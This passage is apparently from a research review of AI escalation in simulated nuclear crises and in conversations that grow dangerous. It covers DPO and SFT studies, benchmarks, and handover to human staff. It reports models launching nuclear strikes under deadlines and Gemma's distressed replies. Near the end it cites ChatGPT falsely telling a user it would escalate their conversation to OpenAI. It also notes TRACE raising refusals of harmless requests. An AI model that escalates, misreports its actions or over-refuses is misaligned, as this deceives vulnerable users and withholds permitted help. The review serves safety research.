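League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, offer a different explanation. They had models play two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own goals and avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, expecting escalation, but the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, they gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms. The players and weapons were the same as in the second version, but this time the game turned nuclear.

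This suggests that the objective matters more than any fixed tendency of the model. The evidence is weak, though, because each version was run only a few times, and League and Dawson say they cannot tell the explanations apart. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, so either difference could explain why their first two versions stayed peaceful.

An experiment in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) partly supports both explanations. A model advises Alpha, the only side with nuclear weapons, in the last round of a board game against Beta. The first nine rounds are fixed, Beta cannot retaliate, and, according to the prompt, Alpha's leaders expect to win. Touchent ran the same prompt 30 times in each of four languages. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched.

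| Alpha's position | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Losing | 97% | 90% |
| Level | 93% | 17% |
| Winning easily | 40% | 0% |

The language the model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the prompt. In the last scenario, given an English prompt, the model launched 37% of the time when told to reason in Japanese and 93% when told to reason in English. (The instruction itself seems to have had a large effect, since the model launched 40% of the time without one.) When reasoning in Japanese, the model often brought up moral costs and millions of deaths, which the prompt never mentioned. Touchent suggests that Japanese texts associate nuclear weapons with their victims more than English texts do.

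Safety labels are probably more plentiful in English than in Japanese, so if they alone had set Claude's limit, it would probably have shown more restraint in English. It showed less, which suggests that pretraining texts are part of the explanation. This result did not hold for every model. GPT-5.2 launched between 93% and 100% of the time in all four languages, even when Alpha was already winning.

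### The same model under four conditions

The newest evidence comes from *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). It describes NDM Bench, which the data company Scale AI built with the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Experts in international relations wrote the 151 scenarios, 76 of which are about escalation. The model advises a real state and picks one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Eight models answered every version of every question five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

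ERNIE chose a nuclear option in 8% of its escalation responses, the lowest share of any model, and GLM did so in 23%, the highest. Nearly all of these choices were threats. Every model chose actual nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

GPT-5.2 was one of the eight, so it has now been through three very different tests of nuclear restraint.

| Test | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
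|---|---|
| NDM Bench, single questions | Under 2% of responses |
| Payne, games without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne, games with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent, one move with no possible retaliation | 93–100% of runs |

These figures aren't directly comparable. A long game gives a model many chances to use a weapon, while Touchent made a launch the surest way to win and limited how long the model could reason. Still, a range from under 2% to 100% makes it hard to say that training has given GPT-5.2 any particular limit on nuclear use. A developer who had tested it only on single questions would have expected much more restraint than Payne found.

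Pressure in the wording had less effect on NDM Bench, perhaps because a sentence about danger affects a model less than twenty turns of losing territory. Sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised GPT-5.2's rate of choosing nuclear options by 4.2 points and DeepSeek's by 8.3, the largest increase.

The state being advised mattered more. Models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The earlier *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) tested other models on foreign policy more broadly and reported that they often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. Which states receive more escalatory advice may therefore depend on the models and questions.

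Jensen and colleagues don't call such differences bias, because states have different doctrines. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. The right label for a threat would therefore depend on the state as well as the situation, and the benchmark has no correct answers to check it against.

The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek, 78% of nuclear answers came from these mixed questions. This inconsistency is bad for anyone relying on the advice, but it could be useful for training. Penalizing the nuclear answer to a mixed question would target a response the model gives, and the model already produces a non-nuclear alternative.

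Scale AI says in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) that the benchmark's results cannot determine why the models differ. The developers have not disclosed enough about their training for anyone to explain the differences.

### Cooler sampling and a moment of reflection

Users can reduce escalation without training the model. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Elbaum and Panter repeated Rivera and colleagues' peaceful-start scenario with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model. They tried lower temperatures and short prompt additions, with ten runs of each. In one addition, they asked the model to think privately about balancing its objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions. In another, they asked it to think about ways to de-escalate.

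| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Reflection on objectives and risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Reflection on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

On the last day, when escalation was worse, the score fell from 11.1 to 6.7 with the lowest temperature and to 6.5 with reflection on de-escalation, about 40% in each case. Adding a summary of research on escalation reduced the average by only 8%. Asking the model for a de-escalation strategy seems to have helped more than telling it how escalation works.

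A model divides every score by a number called the temperature before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. Suppose a model chooses talks with a probability of 95% and an attack with a probability of 5%. This change cuts the probability of an attack to about 0.3%. But if the attack starts at 60%, the same change raises it to 69%, and a temperature of 0.01 makes it practically certain. Lower temperatures are a good defence against rare, erratic choices, like many of DeepSeek's nuclear answers. They would not help if a nuclear strike had become the model's most likely choice, as may have happened with GPT-5.2 near a deadline.

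Elbaum and Panter chose Mistral as a hard test because they believed it had no human-feedback training and expected it to escalate more than the models in the original study. Yet its average of 6.37 was less than a third of GPT-3.5's in that study. The two set-ups were not identical, but the result is another reason not to treat human-feedback training as the main cause of escalation.

If adding a reflection prompt of fewer than 50 words can more than halve escalation, training on an expensive set of negative examples should reduce it further, or at least keep working when users forget to include the prompt. Elbaum and Panter suggest fine-tuning on labelled data as a next step but did not try it. They also didn't measure whether the calmer nations still achieved their objectives, so some of the improvement may be passivity.

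### What counts as a bad move

One study has used preference training in a strategic game, with poor results. In Diplomacy, seven powers compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and give their orders at the same time. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to play a version without negotiation. As an alternative to their own method, they labelled moves by the size of the reward that followed and trained on them with DPO.

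Each player's score was the square of its number of supply centres, divided by the sum of all the players' squares. A player with ten centres whose six opponents had four each would score 100/196, or 51%. Seven equal players would average 14.3% each.

| Training | Score | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on outcome labels | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method | 23.4% | 20.2% |
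| Xu and colleagues' method | 29.3% | 25.2% |

The DPO version was nearly useless. Without fine-tuning, the same Llama model scored 9.9% when it chose orders one unit at a time. If the DPO version also chose orders this way, training made the model much worse.

Xu and colleagues blame the labels. A power may give orders to a dozen units at once, so a bad result doesn't show which order was the mistake. A retreat may look like a failure now and win the game five turns later. The result also depends on what six other players did. Labels based on results are therefore very noisy, and training on them with DPO would penalise many good moves.

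Their own method avoids the problem by scoring individual orders. A search algorithm estimates the value *Q* of each unit's order *a*, given the state of the board *s* and the orders already chosen. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{Q}\,\log \pi(a \mid s, \text{earlier orders})\big]$$

Since *e<sup>Q</sup>* is always positive, this method is weighted imitation, in which the model imitates good orders more than bad ones and never receives a penalty. The method also had much better information than DPO did, so its advantage may not come from the lack of penalties. PPO, which does lower the probability of moves that turn out worse than expected, came fairly close. The comparison is therefore good evidence against noisy labels but weak evidence about penalties in general.

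Preference labels based on winning could teach a model the wrong way to act in a crisis. In Payne's simulations, GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and lost all of them to the other models. It escalated in games with a deadline and won most of them. A developer who labelled those moves by their outcomes would mark restraint as rejected and nuclear strikes as preferred.

Labelling moves by their severity avoids this but has its own problems. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which compares experts and language models in a simulated conflict between the United States and China, sorts actions into aggressive ones and de-escalatory ones, such as "Hold fire unless fired upon". It counts automated defences as aggressive whether a person or an AI system decides when to fire. The paper describes this classification as subjective and uses it only to compare players. If it were used to label training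 data, human and automatic control of the weapons would be marked as equally bad.

Rivera and colleagues' scores are more detailed, but under them one nuclear attack is only about 2.1 times as bad as one violent conventional action. In the earlier crisis example, penalising the nuclear strike was better than rewarding talks only if a nuclear strike was at least 3.6 times as bad as a conventional one. Rivera and colleagues intended the scores only for measuring escalation, but a developer who trained on them would be adopting their ratio as a view about nuclear war.

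### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on responses labelled as unacceptably escalatory and then tested it in a simulated crisis. *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) is probably the closest. It trained a model to imitate 2,847 historical campaign plans, then applied reinforcement learning using 12,340 comparisons in which experts chose the better of two strategic plans. Experts preferred the final model's plans to the imitation-only version's 67.3% of the time, and consistency with military doctrine rose from 84% to 91%.

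So preference training can change how a model plans a war. But the experts judged plans on quality and fit with doctrine, and doctrine may call for escalation. The comparisons showed only that the rejected plans were worse than the alternatives, not that the model must never propose them.

The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base suggests that instruction tuning and human feedback together probably make simulated nuclear attacks rarer. However, finished models can still lose their restraint when the scenario changes. It is not known how much of that restraint comes from negative examples, or whether more of them would make it last under pressure.

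A direct test would be fairly easy to set up, since Jensen and colleagues have released their scenarios and all the models' responses. Experts could label some of the responses as acceptable or unacceptable for the given state and situation, leaving out those they disagree on. One copy of a model would then learn to imitate acceptable responses, while another would train on the same number of labelled responses, including some unacceptable ones to penalise. If the second copy trained on pairs, each pair would need an acceptable response. If both responses were attacks, likelihood displacement could lower the probability of both without making talks more likely.

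The test should use crises unlike those in training, with deadlines and explicit objectives, because models have failed to show restraint under those conditions. It should also include cases in which force is defensible, such as a response to an invasion, so that a model that always gives in doesn't get a perfect score.

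## Conversations that grow more dangerous turn by turn

In many simulated wars, the model picks from a fixed list of actions, so a labeller can see what it did at each step. Ordinary conversations are harder to label because they have no such list. A user may move from complaints about work to thoughts of suicide over an hour, and the labeller has to consider that history and identify the reply that should have been different.

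### A refund that turns into threats

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot for a refund on a kettle. The chatbot asks for the order number, then explains that the return period ended last week. The customer says the kettle was faulty, and the chatbot repeats the rule. The customer threatens to make whoever is responsible regret it, and the chatbot replies that the manager is responsible and works until six. When the customer says they will be waiting outside, the chatbot condemns the threat and brings in a staff member.

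| Chatbot's reply | Label without context | Label in context |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Asks for the order number | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 2. Explains the return period | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 3. Repeats the rule | Acceptable | Acceptable, but unhelpful |
| 4. Gives the manager's hours | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| 5. Condemns the threat and brings in a person | Acceptable | Acceptable |

A labeller who sees each reply on its own approves all five. Training on those labels teaches the chatbot to give out the manager's hours, which is fine for most customers but not for this one.

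A labeller who judges the whole conversation rejects it, and the penalty then applies to all five replies. This makes the fifth reply less likely along with the fourth, even though the shop would like to see the fifth again.

Pairing conversations helps because DPO's reward and penalty cancel over the replies they share, as they do when two responses open with the same words. Suppose the preferred conversation has the same first three replies as the rejected one, but the chatbot brings in a member of staff as soon as the threat appears. The comparison then starts at the fourth reply, though it still includes everything after it.

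Labelling the fourth reply in context is more precise because it teaches the chatbot that a threat changes what it may say. The shop would also need an example in which an angry customer makes no threat and asks when the manager is in, and the preferred answer gives the hours. Otherwise the chatbot might learn to withhold the manager's hours from everyone who complains.

The third reply is hard to label. It broke no rule, so calling it unacceptable would be wrong. But the customer might never have made the threat if the chatbot had offered to look into the fault, so ignoring the reply would overlook the best chance to calm the customer down.

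### Finding the turn that mattered

Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026), in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, looked for the important turn by replacing one user message at a time with neutral text and rerunning the rest of the conversation. If a judge model's harm score fell by at least 0.40, they treated the message as strong evidence. In the refund dispute, replacing the threat would make the reply about the manager's hours harmless.

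They also tested shorter passages and found one that mattered in 638 of 1,217 conversations labeled harmful. In the others, the harm may have built up over several messages. Some may not have been harmful, since two human annotators both confirmed the harm in only 42% of the test conversations without a verified passage.

People looking back over a finished conversation can often agree on which turn made it unsafe. Both annotators judged 117 test conversations at least partly unsafe, and in 108 of these they marked at least one of the same turns as essential. Language models did much worse. When Subramanian and colleagues gave them 587 harmless conversations containing worrying vocabulary, the models blamed at least one message in 82% to 94% of the conversations. Penalties based on such labels would mostly teach a model to avoid certain words.

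The same study trained a detector only on labels for whole conversations. It recognised harmful conversations well, but its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for finding the turn where a conversation went wrong was 6.8, compared with 61.9 when it was also trained on turn labels. The low score is unsurprising because the part of the detector that scores turns had received no training. Still, a developer can't assume that a model that judges whole conversations well can also find where they went wrong.

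Clinicians had more trouble labelling replies in simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm for *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026). Their agreement on specific criteria for the final reply reached a kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For safety labels on every turn, kappa was about 0.03, so the researchers withdrew their turn-by-turn analysis. The annotators in the other study had an easier task because they only had to say which user messages contributed to a known outcome. Turn labels may be usable if labellers answer a narrow question in hindsight, but their quality can't be assumed.

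### Training on more than the last reply

Several methods apply preference training to parts of a conversation. *MUSE* (2025) pairs a safe and an unsafe reply to the same history, then uses DPO's loss with that history as the prompt. Its pairs include risky intermediate turns as well as the final failure, because judging the conversation as a whole can miss those earlier turns. *SDPO* (2025), which trains models for simulated social situations, compares segments of a conversation. In the refund dispute, a segment could run from the complaint about the fault to the reply about the manager.

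*MTSA* (2025) takes what follows into account when valuing earlier replies. It argues that training on only the last reply generalises poorly because the conversation histories in training then differ from those in use. With this approach, the chatbot's unhelpful third reply would get a low value because of the threat that came next, without anyone having to label it unacceptable.

These methods all use both good and negative examples, so we can't tell from their success how much each kind contributed. The same is true of the mathematics results that the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) cites as evidence for multi-turn preference training.

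Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *TRACE*, although they trained only on single replies. They used 400 harmful requests, each with a safe response and a rejected one, and tested the models on seven collections of conversations designed to draw out harmful help. A model failed a conversation if a judge found any of its replies harmful, which is a demanding standard because small risks add up over many turns.

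Their method changes how training uses both responses. In the safe response, it gives more weight to words that lead to a refusal, including words that come before the refusal is obvious. If *r<sub>j</sub>* measures how strongly word *j* itself points to a refusal, its value is

$$G_j = r_j + \lambda\, G_{j+1}$$

Suppose "I" scores 0.6 and "cannot" scores 1.0, and nothing follows "cannot". With λ at 0.5, "I" gets a value of 1.1, slightly more than "cannot", because it leads to the refusal. For the rejected response, the method penalises selected positions and some likely alternatives to the rejected words, so the model can't simply switch to a similar harmful answer.

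Li and colleagues removed each half of the method in turn. The table gives average failure rates for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | Conversations failed, % |
|---|---|
| None | 59.9 |
| SFT on safe responses | 60.3 |
| DPO | 58.9 |
| TRACE, penalties only | 50.4 |
| TRACE, weighted safe responses only | 34.9 |
| TRACE, both | 27.1 |

Here the good responses produced most of the improvement, but only with the special weighting, since ordinary SFT produced none. The penalties then removed almost eight more points. The starting figure is uncertain because the paper lists identical results on all seven tests for an untrained Qwen model, which looks like a copying error. That doesn't affect the comparison between the trained versions.

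The full method also worked on short prompts, where the failure rate on one test fell from 18.6% to 3.3%. But the model refused 17.2% of harmless requests, up from 5.5%. A different setting reduced this to 12.2%, and the failure rate in long conversations was then 31.3%. Part of the improvement therefore probably came from the model becoming more cautious in general.

### Calm and frustrated replies

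The most direct comparison of good and negative examples in escalating conversations concerns the model's own tone. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models tasks such as unsolvable number puzzles and rejected every answer. Over eight turns, the replies of Google's Gemma-3-27B went from polite apologies to capital letters and pleas to stop. A judge model rated how frustrated each reply sounded on a scale from 0 to 10, and Gemma's average rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth.

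To get good examples, the researchers added reassuring sentences to the prompts, kept only conversations that scored 0 or 1 throughout, and then deleted those sentences. For DPO, they paired 280 replies that scored 3 or more with calm replies to the same questions after the same number of turns. For SFT, they used 650 calm replies and 500 ordinary instructions.

DPO cut the share of replies scoring 5 or more from 35% to 0.3%. SFT did not reduce it, and a variant with an enthusiastic teacher's tone made the replies slightly worse. DPO's effect also carried over from number puzzles to factual questions, other users' messages and longer conversations, and scores on mathematics and reasoning tests did not fall.

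The 280 pairs succeeded where 650 demonstrations had failed, which is impressive evidence for negative examples. But the comparison isn't entirely fair. SFT ran for twice as many passes at twice the learning rate, and it made the replies much longer, from 447 words to 836 on one test. Soligo and colleagues suspect that the extra text left more room for emotional language. Running SFT on the 280 calm replies from the pairs, with matched settings, would have better tested whether the negative examples made the difference.

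Plain DPO barely helped in the TRACE experiments, so the source of the pairs may matter a great deal. Gemma's pairs contained its own replies and showed the failure that the tests measured, whereas Llama trained on replies to single harmful requests and had to generalise to conversations in which the harm emerged gradually. The Gemma tests also used mostly scripted complaints, which are easier to withstand than a user who adapts to each reply.

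DPO taught Gemma to avoid very distressed states but not to recover from them. When the researchers started the trained model's reply with very distressed text, 38% of the continuations scored 5 or more, about the same as for the model before instruction training. Demonstrations that begin in a bad state and end calmly might teach recovery, but the study did not try them.

### Users in distress

When the user is in distress, models most often fail by leaving something out. Rein and colleagues tested 25 models on 718 conversations, using criteria clinicians wrote for each conversation. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content but only 46.0% of those for de-escalation. Replies in conversations with several user turns scored lower overall than replies to a single message (68.5% against 74.2%), but this may be because the longer conversations were harder.

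Penalizing harmful replies does little to teach a model what those replies leave out. If a reply fails because it doesn't include a question about whether the user is safe, the model needs an example of a reply that does.

OpenAI used both kinds of example. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the company's work with more than 170 clinicians, some of whom wrote ideal responses while others rated the models' responses. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to desired and undesired behaviour. The table shows how often the earlier and updated versions of GPT-5 followed those guides in difficult test conversations. It also shows how much less often clinicians found undesired responses from the updated model than from GPT-4o.

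| Conversations about | Earlier GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 | Fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% | 42% |

OpenAI also estimates that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. The improvement is large, but we can't credit it to negative examples, because OpenAI did not test them separately from the ideal responses. The automatic scores measure agreement with OpenAI's own guides, and clinicians agreed with each other on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, so a score of 97% doesn't mean nearly every clinician would approve.

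In May 2026, OpenAI reported further training for cases where earlier messages change the meaning of a later request. According to *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It gives no starting rates, so it is unclear how often responses are still unsafe. The update also added short safety notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without these notes.

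Independent tests found a similar pattern. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model variants. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as fiction and roleplay about suicide. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) had found that three of four models got much worse at its most extreme stage. But that stage contained only homicide scenarios, so the subject may have mattered as much as the severity.

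Research on everyday emotional support also mixes the two signals. *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (2025) argues that SFT can't teach a model to tell good strategies from poorer ones, and uses preference pairs instead. *From Generic Empathy to Personalized Emotional Support* (2025) adds an SFT term to DPO. In both, the rejected reply is usually just less helpful, so neither offers much evidence about how to teach a model its limits.

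### Handing over to a person

Sometimes the right reply is to bring in a human. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, treat this as a question of cost. If a person's time costs *c<sub>ℓ</sub>* and a mistake costs *c<sub>w</sub>*, the model should hand over whenever its chance of being right is below

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

If a mistake is four times as bad as taking up a person's time, the model should hand over to a person when it is less than 75% likely to be right. If a mistake is a thousand times as bad, the threshold is 99.9%.

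Researchers used SFT to train Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that compared how bad a mistake would be with how bad handing over would be. Before training, the model made the right choice 62% of the time when a mistake was four times as bad as handing over, and the best prompt raised this to 79%. After SFT, it was right almost every time, including on film recommendations, which its training did not cover. Demonstrations alone were therefore enough to teach the rule, but the study did not test labelled failures.

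The task was much easier than a conversation with someone in distress, because the prompt stated how accurate the prediction was likely to be. Without that figure, the trained model made one up, and its accuracy fell to about 84%. Nobody can give a chatbot a reliable figure for how likely a user is to be in danger. False alarms would also be common because signs of suicidal thoughts are rare. OpenAI estimates that they appear in only 0.05% of messages.

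Waiting can help in a quarrel. *Wait! There's a Way Out* (2026) forecasts when online arguments will turn hostile, and holds back an alarm at a tense moment if simulated next messages suggest the argument may recover. A shop could reasonably wait after the complaint about the faulty kettle, when an offer to investigate might settle things, but it should bring someone in after the threat.

No study here compares labelled failures with demonstrations for teaching a model to hand a user over to human help. The evidence for demonstrations is better, and the gaps Rein and colleagues found are consistent with it. Even when models met every criterion for recognising a crisis, they missed at least one recommended step towards help 35.3% of the time. They still offered some route to a person in 94.5% of a sample of those conversations, so they mostly needed to learn to give more specific guidance.

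Negative examples should be more useful against false claims that a conversation will be handed over to staff. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed a user's month-long conversation with ChatGPT, which had encouraged the user's delusions about saving the world. When the user asked to report this, ChatGPT falsely claimed that it would escalate the conversation to OpenAI for review. In a system that could contact staff, the same words might have been an ideal reply. A labeller who reads only the transcript could easily approve them, so the label has to record whether the system told anyone.
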